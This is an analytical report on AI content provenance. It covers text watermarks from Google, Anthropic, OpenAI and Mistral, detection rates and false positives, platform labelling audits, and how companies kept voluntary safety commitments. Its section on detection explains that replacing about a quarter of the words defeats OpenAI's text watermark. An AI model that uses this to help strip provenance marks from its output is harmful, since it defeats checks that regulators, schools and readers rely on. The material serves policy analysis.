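Google began watermarking text without a legal duty to do so. It put SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website in 2024 and released the method as open-source software, The Decoder reported. It had first tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Google may have had less reason than OpenAI to fear losing users, because it tightly restricted who could use the detector, and students had little reason to leave Gemini over a watermark their teachers could not check. Aaronson admired the decision but found it of limited use to his academic colleagues, who kept asking him for a way to tell whether students had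 used AI.

### The 2026 rollouts

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, days after Article 50 began to apply. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and credits Aaronson's earlier proposal. Models launched from 2 August had to have the watermark from the start, and Anthropic has since added it to models that the law's transition period covered. It now lists 19 models with the watermark, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

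OpenAI followed on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's rollout was correspondingly narrow. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on free and paid plans, would get the watermark over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can switch it on for some models in the API, where it is off by default.

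| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began or announced | 2024 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Where | Gemini app and website | Worldwide, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API worldwide |
| Default | On | On, and users can't turn it off | On for eligible EU users; off in the API |
| Models | Gemini's text models | 19 Claude models | Some models in the API; eligible output in ChatGPT and Codex |
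| Who can use the detector | A restricted group | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Anthropic applied the watermark everywhere because it did not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region, and it is still considering other approaches. OpenAI wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before going further. Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI's choice also limits the commercial risk its users described in the survey. Its main competitors have the same legal duty in the EU, whereas a customer in the United States who dislikes watermarks could still switch to a company without one.

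Because OpenAI limits its text watermark by the user's location, text without a watermark can still reach readers in the EU. For example, an American agency might use ChatGPT to write a brochure for German customers. The AI Act's duty to mark can cover such text, so it is debatable whether OpenAI's limit is enough to comply.

The opt-in also leaves part of the work to developers. A company that builds a writing app for Europeans on OpenAI's API may not know that it has to change a setting to comply. Anthropic's approach is safer in this respect because the watermark is there even if the developer doesn't know about the requirement.

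Mistral published its watermark on 2 December, the last day of the transition period for older generators. For each request, its method chooses at random from several hidden sets of keys, which restores variety when people repeat a prompt. In Mistral's tests, the detector found 91–95% of watermarked 256-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These results are better than OpenAI's published ones despite the stricter threshold, but the companies used different texts.

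Meta's researchers released two text watermarks, TextSeal and TextSeal2, along with the code. Sander and colleagues mention Gemini, Claude and OpenAI as users of text watermarks, but for TextSeal they claim only a release, not use in a chatbot. When Meta agreed to sign the transparency code in July, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) focused on photorealistic media and a tool for detecting images.

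Microsoft's public guidance also covers other media more fully than text. Microsoft adds information to the metadata of images, video and audio that people make with AI in Microsoft 365. Claude's text output is watermarked when businesses use it through Microsoft Foundry, but that was another company's decision. In October, OpenAI was working on watermarking text from its models with cloud partners.

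### Who can check a text

An ordinary reader can't check for any of these watermarks, because Google's and OpenAI's public checkers don't handle text. To check text, a person has to belong to an organisation that the company accepts.

In August, Anthropic announced that it would soon offer a watermark detection API, and Aaronson took this to mean that anyone could use it. But only certain groups may apply to use the version Anthropic introduced. These are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output. A university could qualify, but a parent or an employer probably could not. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

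OpenAI decides on applications case by case and has kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the prompt.

Security is another reason for this caution. Most companies keep text detectors private because an open one could help people remove or forge a watermark, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). That paper proposes using two keys. The company would offer a public detector for one and keep the other private to check whether text that passed the public test was forged. Sander and colleagues built a similar option into TextSeal2, although a test with only the public key is weaker.

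The restrictions fit poorly with the transparency code, which generally calls for open detectors when the public may see the content. Anthropic considers its private preview consistent with its commitments. That is easier to accept for a trial period than for a permanent one, because people mostly see AI-written text in places such as product reviews and emails, where approved researchers are unlikely to check it.

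Private detectors also prevent outsiders from testing the companies' claims. Nemecek and colleagues could confirm only one of Anthropic's five main assurances by testing Claude itself: that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. To measure how well the watermark survives editing, they would need a detector that reports a score. Anthropic's promise that the watermark can't identify a user is even harder to verify. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't put user information in the text, but a company could in principle give each customer a different key and then check which key matched. The two arrangements would look the same from the outside, so only an audit of the keys could show which one a company uses.

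### How often detection works

The main published figures for a commercial text watermark are OpenAI's own, as reported in the press. Rijo reports that the detector, set to a false positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics because the model has less freedom in what it writes.

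The 80% figure is close to the 85% in the worked example with 100 even choices. Doubling the length of the passages raised detection to 95%, but it should have reached about 98% if all the passages had been equally easy to mark. The gap suggests that the model had few choices in some passages, however long they were.

OpenAI also tested what happens when someone replaces words with synonyms. 정 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, a report for a South Korean news site, gives the results for 400-token passages:

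| Words replaced | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Replacing a quarter of the words destroys most of the signal because each token's score depends on the tokens before it as well as the token itself. If the software looks back three tokens, a token keeps its score only if neither it nor any of those three has changed. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves about 66% with their original scores (0.9⁴), and replacing 25% leaves about 32% (0.75⁴). The threshold stays the same, so most passages with 25% of their tokens replaced fall below it.

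Looking back at fewer tokens would make the watermark more durable, but short sequences recur often, so the software would reuse the same random numbers. This could make the writing repetitive and might help outsiders work out the pattern.

These results are much worse than those for SynthID in images, and the editing in OpenAI's test is ordinary. A student who rewrites an essay to sound more natural could easily change a quarter of the words without trying to hide anything. A text watermark is therefore most useful for catching people who paste long answers unchanged, such as spam site operators who publish thousands of pages without reading them.

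### Why a detection means less where marked text is rare

As with images, the share of detections that are wrong depends on how common the watermark is. If a share s of the checked texts have it, and the detector catches a share d of those, the chance that a detected text really has the watermark is

sd / (sd + 0.01(1 − s))

The table uses OpenAI's figures for unedited 200-token passages and for 400-token passages in which someone had replaced a quarter of the words.

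| Share of checked texts with the watermark | Chance that a detection is right, unedited | Chance that a detection is right, edited |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% |
| 1% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 2% |

If a teacher checks 1,000 unedited essays and 10 of them have the watermark, the detector will find about 8 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than half the accused students would be innocent. If 500 of the essays have the watermark, the detector will find 400 and wrongly flag 5.

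OpenAI's regional rollout makes this problem worse outside the EU. The watermark will be rare in American essays even if most American students use ChatGPT, so detecting it in an American essay would be weaker evidence than detecting it in a French one. The same applies to text written before the rollout.

A company can reduce wrong accusations by raising the threshold. In the 200-token example with 100 even choices, a threshold of about 247 lowers the false positive rate to 0.1%, but the detector then catches about 59% of marked passages instead of 85%. If 1% of the texts have the watermark, the chance that a detection is right rises from 46% to about 86%. The higher threshold suits a school, where a false accusation does more harm than a missed case. Someone estimating how much of a website is AI-written might prefer the lower threshold, because they aren't accusing anyone and can correct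 for the known error rate.

The number of wrong detections that Claude's and Gemini's detectors produce in real use is unknown. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrated the detector for its deployed text watermark.

### The dispute over writing quality

Anthropic's announcement drew a stronger reaction than years of Google watermarking had. Many users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*. The objection that got the most attention came from John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), he argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" differs slightly from "He jumped at the opportunity", and Gruber wants a model to always choose the most precise words.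 He accepts compromises over speed and cost because they serve the user, but objects to watermarks because they serve someone else.

404 Media took Gruber's side and quoted the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who complained that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

Gruber described a watermark that sorts words into green and red lists at each step and makes the green ones more likely. His objection applies to existing watermarks that work this way. If "grey" were green and "overcast" red, a moderate boost could raise the chance of "grey" from 20% to about 40%, and the text would drift away from what the model would otherwise have produced.

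Anthropic says that its watermark changes only the source of the random numbers. Goedecke replied to critics that if Claude has an 80% chance of choosing "overcast" and a 20% chance of choosing "grey", it will write "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. Aaronson made the same point more bluntly, saying that until the software picks the words, there are only possible documents and no original for the watermark to damage. A model that always took its most likely word would not need random numbers, but companies generally avoid that setting because it tends to produce worse writing.

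Someone can reasonably share Gruber's complaint about synonyms, but it applies to how language models write with or without a watermark. Claude uses a random number to choose between "leaped" and "jumped" even when its text is unmarked.

In a follow-up that a reader quoted on Aaronson's blog, Gruber said a watermark might leave quality unchanged, but he thought this highly unlikely and expected the companies to show examples if it were true. Asking for examples is more reasonable than his original objection, because SynthID-Text has a setting that does shift the probabilities and outsiders can't inspect which settings Anthropic uses.

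The available tests mostly support the companies. Google compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Google ran both tests itself. Anthropic also found no effect in internal tests, but it has not released pairs of answers with and without the watermark.

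Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the model's random seed. For code, the share of problems solved correctly fell by three percentage points in one model, while the other showed no measurable loss. A three-point drop would matter to a programmer, but seeing it in only one of two models is weak evidence that the watermark generally makes code worse.

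In the same test, detection in code was close to chance. Anthropic expects this, because a program often breaks if one token changes. It says the watermark can use arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments, and has a negligible effect on the program itself. Aaronson is more optimistic about detection and points to variable names, spacing and the order of terms. On the evidence so far, watermarking code has little benefit to weigh against even a small risk of errors.

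### Human writing that carries an AI watermark

The more serious worry is that text people wrote themselves could be attributed to AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could give its own releases an AI mark just by asking Claude to tidy, translate or format them. Monash Lens described users who feared that readers would credit Claude with all the work when it had contributed only a little.

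Light proofreading is unlikely to make a detector flag a person's writing as AI-generated. Anthropic explains that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, and when Claude copies a sentence and corrects a comma, it has almost no choice about the other words. If Claude proofreads a 400-token letter and makes 20 corrections, each an even choice between two options, the average total under Aaronson's scoring rises from 400 to 410, below the threshold of about 448. The detector would flag about 3% of such letters, compared with 1% of letters written without AI.

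Translation is different because Claude picks every word. If half of the 400 tokens in a translated letter were even choices, the average total would be 500. The detector would flag more than 99% of such letters, even if the ideas, argument and structure were all the author's own. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

Treating a detected watermark as proof that AI created the work would repeat the mistake Meta made when it labeled retouched photographs "Made with AI". If a university punished students for any detected watermark, those wrongly punished would mainly be students writing in a second language, since they have the most reason to draft an essay in their own language and ask Claude to translate it.

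## Why companies marked content but often failed to label it

Two assessments of how well AI companies kept their promises produced very different results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories on each of their eight commitments. The companies averaged 92% for watermarking and provenance, their best result, against 53% overall. Two months later, Indicator published its first audit, in which five platforms correctly labelled only a third of AI-generated posts.

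Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues looked at whether companies had built marks for their models' output, while Indicator looked at whether people on social media would see a label.

### How companies scored 92%

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the pledge. They answered every question for every company, 480 answers in total, relying only on documents the company published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

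Four of the questions concern marks:

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it | Example of accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mark for audio | 5 of 7 | Meta had introduced AudioSeal, a watermark for speech |
| A mark for images or video | 7 of 8 | Stability AI had added Content Credentials to its API |
| A tool for recognising its own output | 7 of 8 | OpenAI had built a classifier that estimated whether DALL·E 3 made a picture |
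| Work with others on a common framework | 7 of 8 | Amazon sat on C2PA's steering committee |

The table leaves out companies that got a point automatically because their main models did not produce that kind of content. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI got all four points this way, and Amazon got the one for audio. So 33 of the 59 points awarded were automatic. Companies earned 26 of the 31 points that were not automatic, or 84%. This is still higher than the average for any other commitment, but a perfect score for a company with a text-only chatbot does not measure whether it kept a promise.

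Apple accounts for four of the five missing points. It had said it intended to record AI use in image metadata, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. Apple had signed the pledge only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. Stability AI lost the other point because the researchers found no mark for its audio. Either company might have done more than it published, since the pledge didn't require companies to document their work on marks.

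The standard for earning a point was also low. For images, a company needed only one marked product, because the requirement covered the output of "any of their publicly available AI models". Meta earned the point for a checking tool because it had written about building tools to identify markers at scale. Awarding that point is defensible under the pledge's wording, but it is little evidence of what anyone outside Meta could check.

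Company documents also don't reliably show whether a product works as described. OpenAI, for example, promised metadata on all Sora videos, but some downloads had none. Wang and colleagues relied on company documents partly for fairness, since each company controls what it publishes, but this method gives a company credit for a feature that works only some of the time.

None of the 30 questions concerns labels on social media platforms. This accurately reflects the pledge, in which no company promised such labels. Google, Meta and Microsoft could therefore get full scores for provenance even though their platforms YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn left much of the marked content unlabelled.

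### From 90% marked to 40% labelled

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two measurements can be. Suppose people post 1,000 AI-generated pictures:

| Step | Pictures left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Generators mark 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 80% of the marks survive the upload | 720 | 180 |
| Platforms read 80% of the surviving marks | 576 | 144 |
| Platforms show a label for 70% of the marks they read | 403 | 173 |

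The AI companies could accurately report that they mark 90% of their output even if an auditor found that viewers see a label on only 40% of it. Marking every picture would raise the labeled share only to 45%. If marking stayed at 90% but the three later steps each worked 95% of the time, the share would rise to 77%.

The first figure is close to the result of the September 2026 audit, where 15 of 17 files had machine-readable marks. The later steps worked better than in the example. Platforms labelled 65% of the uploads of marked files, compared with the 45% that the last three invented figures imply. But the uploads were original files that nobody had edited or reposted, and copies in people's feeds have probably lost more of their marks.

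Platforms often failed to label AI-generated content even when it carried marks they could read. Four explanations are worth testing against the record: the work was too hard, companies failed to coordinate, labels cost them money, or nobody was checking.

### Technical difficulty

Some of the labeling work was hard because a platform has to read an upload's metadata before its own software discards it, and Google and OpenAI write that metadata in different versions of the C2PA standard. Meta also found in 2024 that its software could read a mark correctly and still put a misleading label on a photograph.

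Technical difficulty is a weak explanation when a platform fails to label a file whose marks are intact. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC. Instagram apparently began to read C2PA metadata only later, when the standard's first version was already four years old.

Platforms also had plenty of warning about AI video. Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, said social media companies "should have been prepared" (The Star, 2025).

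Many deepfakes in people's feeds probably go unlabelled because labelling them is difficult. When a platform finds no mark, it has to guess whether the content is AI-generated, and it may put an AI label on a real photograph.

### Coordination between companies

In March, Meta AI recorded AI use in one metadata field and LinkedIn checked another, so viewers saw no label. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that consistent labelling "inherently requires some degree of coordination" and that platforms seemed unwilling or unable to coordinate. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher who advises technology companies and governments, thought the platforms might be making "the right kinds of noises" but saw no unified front.

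AI companies and platforms also each have a reason to wait for the other. Marking content does little for an AI company if platforms don't read the marks, and platforms have little reason to build software to read them if few generators add them. By 2024 this was a poor excuse for the platforms, since OpenAI had started adding Content Credentials to its images and TikTok, LinkedIn and Meta had announced plans to use the standard.

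Poor coordination between companies was probably not the main problem, because in the first audit Google and Meta regularly failed to label even the output of their own tools. TikTok did label content from its in-app tool, which suggests that labelling a company's own output was relatively easy. Large companies can also have internal coordination problems, since the team that builds the image generator may rarely talk to the team that runs the upload software. But both teams answer to the same chief executive, who can order them to fix the problem.

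Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also all been on C2PA's steering committee for more than a year before the first audit, so they had a place to coordinate. Mismatched metadata is a good explanation for which files the platforms missed, but it does much less to explain why the mismatches lasted so long.

### Lost views and lost customers

Companies have been much more willing to add invisible marks than visible notices. Google kept its invisible SynthID watermark compulsory in Gemini's output but made the visible logo optional in most countries. OpenAI suggested that it might eventually remove the visible watermark from Sora videos, according to The Washington Post. Meta moved its label for AI-edited pictures into a menu.

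One would expect this pattern if companies worried about losing views or customers. An invisible mark hardly changes a picture's appeal, whereas a label can. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge has pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something, according to a Politico article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The best-documented case is OpenAI's decision to hold back its text watermark, which is a mark rather than a label.

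The files that platforms missed don't fit this explanation well, though. In March, Pinterest missed only Google's pictures, and LinkedIn missed only Meta's. A company trying to protect its views would have no obvious reason to label pictures from two generators but not a third.

Platforms can also gain from labels. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in February 2024 that users had told the company they appreciated transparency about AI. Clegg had an interest in saying so, but Instagram users did later complain when they learned that people they had thought were real were AI-generated. In December 2026 Meta went further and said it would limit the reach of undisclosed AI content, which presumably loses the company some views.

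Commercial worries therefore seem to explain where companies put labels better than they explain which files went unlabelled. They may also explain why companies gave labelling so little priority, but the public evidence for that is circumstantial.

### No outside check

The pledge named no auditor, and Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that the US had no binding rules to make companies follow through. In October 2025, 27 months after the pledge, Indicator, a news site rather than a regulator, carried out an audit that it described as the first of its kind.

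Without outside tests, a company can wrongly believe that its labels work, perhaps because its engineers tested only one kind of file from one device. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need regular audits and shouldn't assume that something works just because a company has launched it. An outsider can post a few pictures and find out within an afternoon that a platform isn't reading their metadata.

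Four of the five platforms scored higher in Indicator's second audit than in its first, and Instagram improved a lot after the second. The audits may not have caused these improvements, because companies were also preparing for new laws and Google had begun adding metadata more consistently.

Publicity did not always lead platforms to improve. Instagram was the only one that didn't improve after the first audit, even though Indicator had reported that Meta was missing content from its own tools. Some companies will also do expensive work on marks without an auditor, as Google did when it developed SynthID.

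Even so, the lack of a check is probably the most important of the four explanations, because it let the other problems last. Incompatible metadata largely determined which files platforms missed, but fixing those faults did little for sales, and until late 2025 hardly anyone outside the companies knew how common they were. This judgement rests on a few platforms and three main audits, so better evidence about what happened inside the companies could easily change it.

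### What companies did before and after the law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 50 began to apply only two years later. Companies therefore had a long time to prepare, and much of what they released in those two years could be a response to the law:

| | Before the Act, to July 2024 | In anticipation, August 2024 to 1 August 2026 | After Article 50 applied, from 2 August 2026 |
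|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in images, audio and video | Google introduces SynthID; OpenAI adds Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images | OpenAI adds SynthID to images and audio; Meta launches Content Seal | Anthropic extends signed metadata to files from its older models |
| Marks in text | Google watermarks Gemini's text | OpenAI keeps its watermark unreleased | Anthropic and OpenAI introduce watermarks; Mistral publishes one |
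| Public checking tools | OpenAI tests an image classifier as a research preview | Google adds checks to the Gemini app; OpenAI and Meta preview tools | Google opens its SynthID Detector website to everyone |
| Labels on platforms | Meta and TikTok begin automatic labels; YouTube asks creators to disclose | YouTube begins automatic labels | Meta limits the reach of undisclosed AI content |

The first column shows that the law did not prompt companies to develop the basic technology, and the pledge may not have either. Google announced SynthID for images only a month after signing, so it must have begun the work earlier. Companies had other reasons to act, including concern about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, though the EU was also negotiating the AI Act at the time.

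Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies. That may be what happened with marks. By the time experts drafted the transparency code, major products already used signed metadata and invisible watermarks, so the drafters could ask for them without relying on an untested method.

### What the law added

For text, the law seems to have made nearly all the difference at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI left its first watermark unused for about three years, then introduced one in ChatGPT only for users in the EU, saying it did so "to comply with the EU AI Act". The company and product are the same in the US, so if better methods or lower costs had been the main reason, OpenAI would have had much less cause to leave out American users.

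Anthropic also wrote that it and several other major providers were adding text watermarks to comply with the Act. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help page update rather than a product announcement, and took this as a sign that the watermark was meant for compliance.

Low cost and technical progress mostly just made compliance easier, and the August 2026 deadline mattered more. Anthropic's text watermark needs no extra tokens, so the company does not expect it to make Claude more expensive to use. But Google released the underlying method as open source in 2024, so if cost had been the main obstacle, Anthropic could have adopted it almost two years before the deadline.

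The drafters of the code also tried to limit the effect on quality. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with major providers. Exempting shorter texts may have made it easier for companies to accept a duty they had avoided when it was optional.

For images, the causes are much harder to separate. OpenAI adopted SynthID eleven weeks before Article 50 began to apply. In its May announcement, it gave the fragility of metadata as the reason and did not mention the AI Act. But metadata had been just as fragile in 2024, when OpenAI began adding it to images. Most likely, OpenAI already wanted a more durable mark, Google had made one easy to adopt, and the law set a deadline. The law may have brought adoption forward by a year or two, but that is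 little more than a guess.

The law has also changed what business customers want. In 2023, Andrew Ng worried that businesses would avoid a model that marked its output. A business with a legal duty to mark may now prefer such a model, because otherwise it has to add the marks itself. OpenAI now tells customers who have provenance duties of their own that its marks are "easy to carry-forward, without additional investment from customers." AI companies therefore have a commercial motive to mark content, though it exists largely because of the law.

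The law is probably also a major reason companies offer checking tools. From 2 August 2026, California required them for generators with more than a million monthly users. Most of the 13 companies that Indicator and WITNESS examined that month still had no public detector. But some of the 13 had publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws applied, which suggests that the laws reached companies that the voluntary pledges had not. The best way to measure this effect would be to repeat the 2025 survey of 50 image generators, which found that only 19 marked their output.

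The effect on labels is the least certain. Instagram improved most between March and September 2026, but Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label what their users post. Meta may have been preparing for California's rules for large platforms, which begin in January 2027, or responding to India's, which had applied since February 2026. It may also have been responding to bad publicity, or have found C2PA metadata more useful to read as more generators added it. All of these probably helped, but the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

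California's rules should provide better evidence. If platforms start showing provenance information to Californians but not to people in states without such a law, the comparison will be almost as clean as the one for OpenAI's text watermark. If they make the change everywhere at once, researchers will have to look for a sudden improvement around January 2027, which would be much easier to detect with regular audits before and after that date.

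## What the record predicts for other voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold back any they can't make safe. Most of these promises are harder for outsiders to check than the promise to label content. If the lessons of the labelling record apply more generally, they should help predict which of these promises companies will keep.

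Five features went with delivery. Companies did best when they could ship a finished product, such as a watermark, and needed no other company's help. They added cheap invisible marks more readily than visible notices that might put people off. Most platforms improved after outsiders tested them, and OpenAI watermarked ChatGPT's text only when EU law required it. Each feature suggests a prediction:

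| Feature | Prediction | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete product | Companies keep promises to build or publish a particular thing more often than promises to "support" or "prioritise" something | Vague promises do equally well |
| Control by one firm | Companies do more when they need nobody else's cooperation | Joint promises do equally well |
| Low cost | Companies do less as a promise costs more money, customers or time | Companies keep expensive promises as often as cheap ones |
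| Visibility | Companies do more when outsiders can check | Hidden promises do equally well |
| Legal deadline | Work speeds up shortly before a law applies, and promises without a law slip or weaken | Promises with no law behind them hold up equally well |

The prediction about visibility is the hardest to test fairly, because there is least evidence about the promises nobody can check.

### The other White House promises

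Wang and colleagues, who gave companies an average of 92% for marks, scored the rest of the 2023 pledge in the same way. Total scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Four of the commitments concern safety testing and security:

| Commitment | Average score | What most or many companies showed | What few companies showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 53% | Membership of a forum (16 of 16) | Sharing non-public information with government (2) |
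| Red-teaming | 35% | Tests by outsiders (8) | Tests covering every listed risk (2) |
| Vulnerability reporting | 34% | AI systems included in an existing bug bounty (7) | New bounties, contests or prizes (4) |
| Model-weight security | 17% or 23% | Security practices for weights (5) | A programme to detect insider threats (2) |

In red-teaming, people attack a model or try to misuse it to find dangerous behaviour before customers do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the pledge's list, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Amazon described several rounds of tests but gave no evidence that it had tested for self-replication. A company can red-team its own model without anyone else's cooperation, so the prediction about control suggests a better score than 35%. But thorough testing is expensive, and few outsiders can tell whether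 it took place.

Information sharing needs a partner, yet it scored highest of the four. Every company got one of the four available points for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which takes little effort to join. Without that point, the average falls to about 38%, which is still no worse than red-teaming, so this result doesn't support the prediction about control either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

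Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score for protecting them of 17% if Palantir gets none of the three points and 23% if it gets all three. Either is the lowest score for any commitment. This fits the predictions about cost and visibility, since good security is expensive and outsiders rarely see it.

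The predictions fail most clearly on vulnerability reporting. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, is a concrete programme that one company can run alone, is visible to outsiders, and costs a large company little. Those four features should have led to high scores, but eight of the 16 companies scored zero, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia. Perhaps companies were reluctant to invite strangers to find embarrassing behaviour, or found it hard to define a flaw in a model's answers.

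Scores also differed greatly by company, which the five features don't account for. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies with large safety teams probably do more and publish more, and the scores can't separate the two.

The commitment to report publicly on models is a better test of how cost affects compliance. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published results of adversarial tests. A company could put all of this in the same document, so the effort of writing it is unlikely to be the obstacle. Companies have less commercial reason to publish evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon than to publish a good benchmark score, which helps sell the model.

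An early promise outside the pledge also went badly. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Such tests need cooperation with a government body and can delay a launch, so both the control and cost predictions suggest that promises to allow them will be hard to keep.

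### Work that companies may have done in private

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. It does not show that the company did nothing. Adobe, for example, red-teamed its image generator Firefly but got no point for internal testing because it did not make clear which risks it had covered. The companies had promised to publish information under only one commitment, the one on public reporting.

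A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction for some promises than for others. A bug bounty works only if outside researchers know about it, so a company with no public trace of one probably had none. Even this inference can fail, since Anthropic's bounty was by invitation. A company with excellent security for its model weights, however, has a good reason not to describe it, so the low average for that promise may reflect secrecy more than poor security.

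Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could help thieves but think companies could still say more, since at least one company had disclosed each of the practices they looked for, apparently without harm. A company can indeed confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how it works, but that doesn't help an outsider judge whether the programme would catch anyone.

An outsider can check whether a company marks its AI-generated images by making one and inspecting the file, but cannot safely test the company's security by trying to steal its model weights. The low score for weight security is therefore much weaker evidence of a broken promise than a platform's failure to label a marked video.

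### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below them.

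A framework is a document that one company can write and anyone can look for. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiled its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no frameworks from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

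About 60% of the signatories produced the promised document, a decent rate for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. The contents were much weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

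Those industries have had decades of practice, so the standard is demanding. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

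Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The White House pledge was similarly vague in calling for "robust" marks. The prediction about concrete products therefore holds in a narrow sense, since most companies delivered a document but many kept wide discretion over what it required them to do.

### How companies revised their own promises

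Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments less specific or weaker without a clear justification. Frequent revision can be sensible in a fast-changing field, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves a framework or weakens it.

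The direction is clearer on pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its expert panel grades harshly, with Anthropic's C+ the best overall grade in July 2026. But the finding on pause promises concerns what the companies' documents commit them to, and doesn't depend on the grades.

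Of the comparisons here, Google DeepMind best supports the prediction about cost. The same report praises its "strong watermark protection" and tells it to reverse its backsliding on pauses. Adding a watermark costs Google very little per picture, whereas during a pause it could lose months of sales and fall behind its competitors.

The debate over slowing or pausing AI development also resembles the history of text watermarks. OpenAI's leaders feared that customers would leave for a rival that didn't watermark its text, and companies now fear that a rival will keep training while they stop. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for some form of slowdown or pause, but only if other well-resourced companies stopped too, under terms that outsiders could verify.

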